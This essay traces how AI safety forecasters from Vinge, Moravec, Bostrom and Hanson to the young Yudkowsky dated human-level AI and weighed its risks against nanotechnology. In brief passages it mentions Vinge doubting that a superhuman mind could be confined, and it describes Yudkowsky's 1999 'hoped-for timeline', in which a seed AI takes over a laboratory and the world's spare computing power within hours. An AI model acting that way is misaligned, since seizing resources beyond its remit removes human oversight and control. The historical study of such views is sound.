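# How the AI safety community's views on timelines and risk changed, from the 1990s to the 2020s

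## Who the community was and what it was forecasting

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and volunteers who think advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm and want to reduce that danger. Since the 1990s its members have published forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence and how likely the result is to be a disaster. In the late 1990s some of the most active writers expected humanity to be destroyed first by molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology for building objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines, and hoped AI would arrive in time to prevent this. By the late 2000s leading writers considered AI itself the main danger. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, later changed both when they expected human-level AI and what kind of machine they expected it to be.

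Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Writers have defined AGI differently, so a forecast of it means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence means an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field.

### Precursors

Worry about machines overtaking people is older than the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running one of the community's main organisations, compiled a dated list of the relevant ideas up to 1993. It begins with Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and wanted all of them destroyed. It also includes John von Neumann, who lectured in 1949 on automata that could build automata more complex than themselves, and Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines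 to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concluded that these ideas grew over many decades as they passed from person to person, rather than coming from a handful of great thinkers.

The most important argument came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (written in 1965, published in 1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast it would happen. It also depends on the assumption that each improvement doesn't make the next one much harder to find, and people have disputed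 that assumption ever since.

Good did attach a date to the machine itself. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He also saw the danger, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted on the wiki page *Timeline of AI safety*). The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related case in 1988. He argued that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a culture has to build them anyway because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive, and only a very capable culture will survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer on AI risk, took a similar position in 1999,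 with nanotechnology in place of the asteroid.

In 1970 I. J. Good called for an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the subject its popular name, the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows.

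### The groups

Little like this community existed before 1991, when the Extropian mailing list opened. The Extropians were technological optimists who wanted to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of biology. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, most of them American, with a 30-year-old from Bristol, Max More, as the prime mover. Their magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*, and their email list was very busy. Participants included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who later did much to shape the debate, and Eric Drexler, the main theorist of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the world for that technology, and many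 of the same people attended its gatherings.

Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, for the strangest part of the conversation. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky used for how startling people find a future technology. An early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the main topic was AGI, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default.

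Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, after discussing the idea at a Foresight gathering that May. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals that are good for humans. The oldest organisation in the field therefore began as a project to build such an AI. *Timeline of AI safety* records that its mission later changed to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, and most people now call the problem it took up alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend.

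Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, he founded it with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the technology writer James Martin. The institute's work made existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) a respectable academic subject. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls an early focus on the ethics of human enhancement. He dates the turn to AI as a primary research topic to about 2011, when a chapter on AI had grown too long for the book Bostrom was writing. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

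Meanwhile, the discussion had reached a larger audience. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there on reasoning, probability and AI led to LessWrong, a community site he launched in February 2009. From about 2013, its readership increasingly overlapped with the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. This connection brought in substantial funding when Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

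The people who build AI systems joined the community last, though Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind had spoken at an FHI conference in January 2011. Paid safety research at companies and universities grew mostly after OpenAI was founded in 2015 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. An academic chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, places the movement's rise from niche to mainstream in the 2020s, after generative AI had reached the public.

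### When, how dangerous, and by what date

People who ask what the community "thinks about AI risk" usually run together three numbers.

- **The timeline** is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. A careful one takes the form of a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050.
- **The conditional risk** is the probability that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, given that somebody builds it.
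- **The risk by a date** is the probability that such a catastrophe has happened by, say, 2050. It depends on both of the other numbers.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2050, and a 20% risk that it will cause a catastrophe if it is built. If the catastrophe would follow quickly after AGI, her probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. After seeing an impressive new system, she raises her probability of AGI by 2050 to 80%. Her probability of catastrophe by then rises to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 16%, although she thinks AGI is exactly as dangerous as before. Ben gives AGI by 2050 only a 20% chance but puts the risk of catastrophe if it is built at 50%. His overall figure is 10%, the same as Ann's original one, although he considers AGI less likely by 2050 and more dangerous than she does.

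The multiplication is a simplification. If the catastrophe would take decades to unfold, the true figure for 2050 is lower than the product. The conditional risk may also depend on when AGI arrives, since an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. In that case, Ann has to multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance of catastrophe by 2050 if it arrives then, and add up the results.

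A person's estimate of the conditional risk also depends on how quickly they expect AI to go from roughly human-level to far more capable, a transition called the takeoff. A "hard" or "fast" takeoff lasts days to months, which leaves little chance to correct a mistake, while a "slow" one lasts years.

"P(doom)" is an informal term for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people who quote a P(doom) assume that AGI will arrive, while others include the chance that it never does, and only some have a date in mind. The number alone doesn't show which assumptions a person made, so two estimates from different decades, or even from the same panel discussion, may not be comparable.

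The probability that humanity suffers a catastrophe from any cause is different from all of these. A person can put the conditional risk from AI at 20% and still want AI sooner, if they believe humanity's odds are worse without it. Good and Moravec both reasoned roughly this way, and a reader who looks only for statements about the danger of AI will misread much of what people wrote in the 1990s.

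### How an average can move while nobody changes their mind

Suppose a group has 20 members who each put the conditional risk at 10%. If 30 people then join because the subject worries them, and each puts the risk at 40%, the group's average rises from 10% to 28% and its median from 10% to 40%. Polls taken before and after would show a large rise in concern even though nobody had changed their mind.

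Changes in who belongs to the community can also hide a real change in views. If the original 20 people double their estimates from 10% to 20%, and 80 newcomers join with estimates of 5%, the average falls to 8% even though everyone who changed their mind became more worried. Departures also affect the average, which rises if the least worried people lose interest and leave.

There is good reason to expect all this here. FHI began with three salaried researchers besides its director and had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, so most of the staff by then had not been there at the start. Organisations concerned about AI also tend to recruit people who already worry about it. Even the early groups had a lot of turnover. Atkins, in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* (2001), complained that few real Extropians seemed to be left on the Extropian list and that newcomers had made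 it almost unusable. This was one irritated man's impression, without a head count, and another subscriber thought it harsh. Still, comparing the list's mood in 1997 with its mood in 2001 may mean comparing two different groups of people.

A history that follows only the people who later joined AI safety organisations will make the change of opinion look more unanimous than it was. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports on a debate among More, Yudkowsky and other veterans of the list's early discussions. Yudkowsky still saw advanced AI as a major existential risk, while others stressed the existential risk of *not* building it. The clearest evidence that people changed their minds is a pair of dated statements by the same person on the same question, made years apart.

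### The evidence and its weak points

Such pairs exist because these people wrote so much down. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable copy of the old archive, with about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The messages are dated and show what people wrote at the time, unchanged by hindsight. Some Extropians also made formal predictions. *A double feature on the Extropians* notes that in 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others predicted dates for developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids.

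The archive also over-represents people who post often. It averages about 65 messages per author, but in most forums a few enthusiasts write far more than that, and subscribers who only read don't appear at all. The early years are also incomplete. Muehlhauser believed that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. Wei Dai, who hosts a copy of the archive, pointed out that it contains posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser agreed that he had probably got the year wrong. That still leaves about five years without a public record. In the message *Re: Nextropians*, More told the list that he had kept practically all of its messages since 1991 or 1992, so at least one person had a copy of the missing years.

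Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but they rely on memory. The SL4 subscriber quoted above admits to being unsure when several things happened, and a writer who knows the outcome will find it hard to recall how uncertain it seemed at the time.

Surveys put the same question to many people, including those who never post online. Organisers of conferences on catastrophic risk or AGI have polled attendees, but people who think the subject is silly don't attend, and attendees with strong views are probably the most likely to respond. The samples are also small, and the audience changes from one conference to the next. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in general since 2016. These surveys reach well beyond the community, though recipients still choose whether to answer.

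Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where volunteers enter probabilities on public questions, keep a continuous, dated record of forecasts and score each one once the answer is known. However, the volunteers are self-selected, and the group forecasting on a question changes over the years. The wording of the question also determines what counts as AGI, sometimes in ways that few researchers would choose. Scoring is a harder problem, because *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* observes that some of the whole field's concerns may only bear out in the future, which limits useful feedback. A good record on questions that close within a year or two is some evidence of skill, but it is weak support for a forecast about 2050. It is even weaker support for a forecast about extinction, which no platform could score as correct.

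## Forecasts of machine intelligence from computer speed in the 1990s

Most 1990s forecasts of when machine intelligence would arrive came from one argument. Its proponents estimated how much computing the human brain does, then used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, to work out when a computer would do as much. They then gave some reason to expect the software at about the same time or soon after. Anyone can check the first two steps, but the last is much harder to put a number on, as proponents mostly admitted.

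### Vinge's window

The best-known forecast is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium in which Vernor Vinge claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt, an acquaintance, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

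The event in question is broader than AGI. Vinge listed four ways in which it might come about:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on its steady improvement over the previous decades.

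Vinge expected self-aware machines only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains, because writing the software would involve false starts and experiments. He also reported disagreement about the brain's computing power at a workshop in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude too slow. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings in speed, or 33 to 50 years if speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. If the minority was right, Vinge thought the Singularity might never happen, because designing better chips would become too complex for people well before the gap closed.

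He considered human extinction possible, doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind confined, and thought competition would make any ban ineffective.

In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same window of 2005 to 2030. He called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future". Part of his evidence was again hardware, which he judged to be on track with Moravec's projections.

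### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

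The last step depends on scaling by size. Moravec also gave neuron counts of about 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead would put the brain at 10¹² instructions per second, slightly slower than the fastest computer of 1997. He offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check on his figure. It had beaten Garry Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, 1/30 of his estimate for a whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and 1/30 is the value needed to make Deep Blue's speed consistent with his estimate.

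Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore forecast when the hardware would become cheap, and estimated that 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He gave a looser date for machines that could interact as intelligently as any human on any subject: within about another half century, which means around 2050.

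He also thought slow computers explained why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the power available to AI researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. If he was right, thirty years of failure was weak evidence of what would happen on faster machines.

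The inventor Ray Kurzweil later took a similar argument to a much larger public. He traced the exponential growth of computing back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical machines, and treated Moore's law as the latest part of this longer trend. An archived encyclopaedia article, *Technological singularity*, gives his date for the Singularity as about 2045, the date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected superhuman AI around when all the world's computers together have more computing power than human brains. His 2045 is compatible with Moravec's 2020s because Moravec's date is about what a single cheap machine can do, while Kurzweil's is about the whole world's computers.

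### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, gave the fullest version of the argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. By his definition, a superintelligent machine had to surpass people in wisdom and social skills as well as in science.

His upper estimate of the brain's power counts the signals that pass between neurons:

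10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. For the lower estimate he took Moravec's 10¹⁴. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the rest of the brain, and if anything expected it to be less so, since evolution has probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

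The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom used a form of Moore's law in which speed doubles every 18 months, although the latest data suggested 12. The number of years until computers reach a target speed is the doubling time in years multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target speed ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²)).

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Year, at 12 months per doubling | Year, at 18 months per doubling | Bostrom's dates |
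|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (rounded) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | – |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

The calculation is correct, apart from a discrepancy of a year in the 2008 date. His later dates match the unrounded product, although the text gives the rounded one. Much of the method's appeal is that the date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The two estimates in the table differ by a factor of a thousand or more, but a factor of a thousand is only ten doublings, so it moves the date by just 10 to 15 years.

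Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers, and not just weapons laboratories, could use such machines. He also wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012. The dates of 2015 and 2024 therefore depend on the trend continuing past that point, and he defended them mainly by citing new chip technologies already under development.

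### Where the software would come from

Bostrom proposed finding out how the brain learns, giving a computer the same learning rules and a similar starting structure, and then raising it much as people raise a child. Cameras and microphones could already supply the experience. He didn't expect anyone to program a mind by hand, and he dismissed CYC, a project whose staff had spent over a decade typing facts and rules into a database, as unlikely to convince a sceptic.

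Bostrom thought it unlikely that each human ability depends on its own intricate inborn wiring. If it did, the plan would fail, because neuroscientists would have to work out all of that wiring. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex when they read Braille. Young children can often recover abilities after damage to the cortex, because other regions take over. If the cortex starts out as flexible, general-purpose tissue, a few learning rules may account for most of what it does. Bostrom believed researchers were not far from knowing those rules.

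This is a good argument that the problem is smaller than it looks, but it doesn't give a date. Bostrom estimated about fifteen years, which meant 2012, and called this "a wild guess". Bostrom (1997) had used the same words and figure in a draft dated 10 December. His main reason was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had come a long way since. The software date is therefore a guess about a young science, unlike the hardware dates, which rest on decades of measurements.

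Moravec was less hopeful about directly imitating nervous systems. In his 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, he called this approach very slow, partly because examining working brains is tedious.

### The postscripts

Bostrom checked his forecast against new hardware in dated postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he noted that the US government had ordered a machine that would perform 10¹³ operations per second in 2000, which was on trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware seemed to be moving "somewhat faster than expected", because IBM was planning a machine for around 2005 that would be a hundred times faster than the one the government had ordered.

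Bostrom's shorter and more cautious paper from the same year, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), argued only that nobody was justified in dismissing the possibility of greater-than-human machine intelligence within fifty years. Assuming a two-year doubling time, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019. That date follows only if the doubling starts from IBM's planned machine. Starting from the fastest computer that existed in 2000, which he put at 10¹³ operations per second, gives about 2027.

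In October 2005 Bostrom reported that the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had begun to simulate a small column of cortex in much finer detail than he had assumed. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a possible new upper estimate about a hundred times the old one.

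Bostrom gave a probability only in the last postscript, from March 2008, where he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, all things considered. He explained that he had meant to outline *a case* for superintelligence by then, without denying that someone could make a case against it. The original abstract therefore doesn't state his best guess, at least as of 2008. He gave no figure in 1998, so the papers don't show whether he had become more doubtful by 2008.

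### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, accepted that computers would match the brain's power. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if this happened long before anyone could write software as good as the brain's. The brain is among the most complex systems known, and designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt.

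Hanson suggested that copying a brain could be easier than designing one. An upload is a detailed copy of a particular person's brain, running on a computer. To make one, scientists would need a good model of small units such as synapses or cells, and a way to record the state of every unit in a real brain and how they connect. They wouldn't need to understand how the units produce thought together. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Unlike Bostrom's plan, Hanson's didn't require researchers to discover the brain's learning principles.

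The order matters because uploads would begin with human minds and motives. Hanson's worries about them were economic. A skilled worker could be copied as fast as factories could build computers, and wages would fall towards the lowest amount any copy would accept.

His other objection was to the claim that change would be rapid once superhuman intelligence exists. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, pointed out that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person doubled about every 35 years. Cheaper computing hadn't made the rest of the economy grow at the same rate, because production needs many inputs and is limited by those that improve most slowly. Even free electricity generation would have little effect in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

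His model shows what explosive growth would take. In it, *s* is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, and *i* is the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. People discount the future at 3% a year, and population grows at 1.4%. The return on the worst project that anyone funds is then

(3% − 1.4%) ÷ (*i* − *s*)

Hanson set *i* at 50% and estimated *s* at 34% for 1995, which gives a return of 10%. Growth can become explosive only as *s* approaches *i*, because the divisor then shrinks towards zero. He estimated that *s* had risen from 25% in 1905 to 34% in 1995, about a tenth of a percentage point a year. At that rate, *s* would reach 50% in another 160 years, which fits his own answer of "roughly another century and a half". He admitted that the 50% was somewhat arbitrary, but the date hardly depends on it because the ratio of *s* to *i* is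 what matters.

That forecast is about very fast economic growth, so human-level AI could arrive much earlier without contradicting it. Hanson also allowed that a single technology could bring the date forward if it made almost all kinds of capital more productive, but he asked anyone who believed in such a technology to explain in standard economic terms why it would have that effect. Machines that can do any human job look like the obvious candidate, because they would remove the shortage of skilled labour that causes many of his bottlenecks. The uploads Hanson himself wrote about would also remove that shortage.

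Later in 1998 Hanson tried to get that explanation from Vinge. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied. They all then continued the discussion on the Extropian mailing list for two weeks in September. The selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) contain the central exchange. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he raised two problems. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to make a difference, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson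 replied that even then the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge declined to defend a particular speed. He restated his position as two modest claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued and that progress after it would be harder to understand. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans exist. Hanson had shown that no one had worked out an argument for very rapid change, but not that change would be slow. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the fast view on the list, returned to the question at much greater length ten years later.

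### What happened when the hardware arrived

The forecasts predicted computer speed well. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, within Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. The speed of the fastest machine had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997. On the standard supercomputer benchmark, America's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, both within his range of 2015 to 2024. Moravec's $1,000 target is harder to judge, but graphics cards at about that price reached 10¹⁴ operations per second in the early 2020s, if the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use counts.

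AGI did not arrive on any of these dates, partly because the brain's computing power was never a single known number. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ and Blue Brain's of 2 × 10¹⁹ differ by a factor of 200,000, and either is defensible, depending on how much biological detail is kept. Only a working artificial mind could settle how much of that detail matters, so observers could not name a year when the hardware became sufficient.

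The agreement among forecasters was also weaker evidence than it looked, because any mistake by Moravec would have carried over into the others' forecasts. Vinge cited Moravec's hardware curve in 1993 and relied on his projections again in 2010. Bostrom took his lower estimate from Moravec, and in March 1998 he announced Moravec's paper to the Extropian list in his message *ANNOUNCEMENT*.

The software didn't arrive in the way Bostrom expected either. By 2012 neuroscientists had not worked out how to build a mind. The method that succeeded was backpropagation, which trains a network by working backwards from its errors to adjust each connection. Bostrom had written in 1998 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. He was right to favor machines that learn, but he should not have discounted backpropagation. Hanson was right that the hardware could be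 ready well before the software, but nobody has uploaded a human brain.

In his 1998 reply to the commentators, Vinge said that the most likely obstacle to the Singularity was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same small amount of usefulness. He didn't claim that this was true, but he thought the second most likely outcome was that the Singularity would never happen because people would never learn to manage complex software. As a test, he proposed watching how engineers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint, and if they turned to non-deterministic, biological ones, the Singularity was probably coming. Neural networks fit the second description much better, because their abilities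 come from training rather than from rules written by a programmer.

Moravec's claim that AI improves when researchers get faster machines has also held up well, since deep learning needed far more computing power than AI laboratories had in the 1990s. Hardware is therefore useful for estimating when AGI becomes plausible, though not when it will exist. The 1990s calculations estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and left out what it would take to develop one. A computer as fast as a brain would need years to learn what a child learns, and its designers would have to repeat that training many times to find a design that worked. Moravec saw part of this, and imagined factories training robot minds on computers a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, but he didn't include the extra computing when he estimated a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 brain-based forecast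 did include it, by estimating the computation needed for training.

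## Nanotechnology as the nearer danger, and AI as the way out (1986–2002)

Most hardware forecasts of the 1990s put human-level AI between 2005 and 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive sooner, and to destroy humanity unless someone built a superhuman AI first. He took the basic fear from Eric Drexler, who had described it in 1986, and much of the rest of his argument from a 1997 paper on arms races.

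### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed a molecular machine, which he called an assembler, that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bond where a program directs instead of wherever they collide. A single assembler placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to put together a gram of carbon, so Drexler proposed having assemblers build more assemblers.

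Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his estimate of how long a copy would take. The arms, tape readers, chemical processors and computer add up to less than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy then does the same, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and the time it takes to reach a given mass is

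1,000 seconds × log₂(target mass ÷ mass of one machine)

A machine made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg. After 10 hours, or 36 doublings, there are 69 billion machines, which together weigh about a milligram. They weigh a tonne after 18 hours and as much as the Earth after 38, which leaves less than a day to respond if they are first noticed at a tonne.

Drexler recognised that no real population would grow that far, because replicators need energy and raw materials. He worried that they might use living things as raw materials or outcompete them for sunlight. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he warned that artificial plants no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real ones with "an inedible foliage". People came to call the scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere "grey goo".

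An accident like this requires a machine that can survive outdoors, feed on common materials and run without outside instructions. A factory needs none of those abilities, and by 2004 Drexler was arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports. Careful engineers could therefore avoid the accident, but their care wouldn't stop people who want a weapon, so several writers worried more about nanowar, the large-scale military use of nanotechnology.

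### Why nuclear deterrence might not carry over

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the fullest argument about nanowar. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) started from the observation that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker with the few warheads it has left, so neither side gains much by striking first or by owning another thousand warheads.

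Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to undo this. Factories that could copy themselves would let a country multiply its forces quickly and cheaply, so each rival would feel pressure to start first. If forces doubled every week, a country that started four weeks late would face an enemy 16 times its size. Once both sides had armed heavily, their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, and whichever struck first would have the advantage. New weapons might also disable the nuclear arsenals that had kept the peace. He thought the danger would be greatest when the technology was just emerging, because nobody would know what a rival had built in secret.

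Yudkowsky found this convincing, but Gubrud's paper supports only part of what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Gubrud thought that no country was close to building assemblers. He expected a serious effort to cost billions of dollars, and several countries to succeed at about the same time. He proposed a political remedy of arms control, verification and eventually a shared international security system. He also saw AI as part of the danger, because he thought military production run by advanced AI would be destabilising in the same way as self-replicating factories.

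### Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1999

On 5 January 1999 a subscriber to the Extropian list invited others to describe, for fun, how the next few major technologies might turn out. Yudkowsky, who was 19, replied with *Major Technologies* (1999). He expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. He predicted that researchers at the Foresight Institute or at Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, would naively publish what they knew, and that someone would turn the Earth into grey goo. As precautions he suggested truth tests for everyone involved, having researchers work only in groups of three, and a laboratory on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought this last one unlikely.

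His "best hope" was a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought the "most probable kill" was grey goo, or a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected one of these outcomes by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

By March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", in a message quoted on 25 March in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). He expected nanowar before 2015 and considered 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman. His most optimistic date for his own AI project, Elisson, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003.

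In his central case, then, humanity lost the race by at least five years. The 30% was his estimate of the chance that things would go better than that and humanity would survive. Most of the danger he was counting came from nanotechnology, so the remaining 70% is not an early P(doom) from AI.

*The next 100 months*, a message from October 1999, gives a more cheerful schedule, which he labelled his "hoped-for timeline". In it the Singularity Institute, which didn't yet exist, borrows the world's spare computing power on 8 January 2008. The seed AI begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and makes an assembler, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened everywhere. This was a wish rather than a forecast, but it shows how fast a takeoff he had in mind. It also shows that he objected to nanotechnology only in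 human hands, since an AI gets assemblers in his best case.

### The deadline in *The Plan to Singularity*

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised 2000) set out a schedule based on these fears. It begins by claiming that AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. In January 1999 he had named grey goo first, but by this time he considered nanowar far more likely and far more deadly.

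He dated each technology in what he called "Current Rate No Singularity" time, meaning the year it would arrive if work continued at the current pace and no other technology on the list arrived first to speed it up.

| Technology | Year at the current rate | Years after nanotechnology (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012, revised to 2010 or earlier | – |
| Adults modified to think more rationally | 2015 | 5 |
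| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Devices linking brains and computers | 2020 | 10 |
| People modified as children begin contributing | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | 50 |

In 1995, Wired quoted Drexler as predicting that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky started from this date, combined it with other experts' guesses, and allowed for progress since then. He estimated a 50% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2012, a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. He later moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, after a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments.

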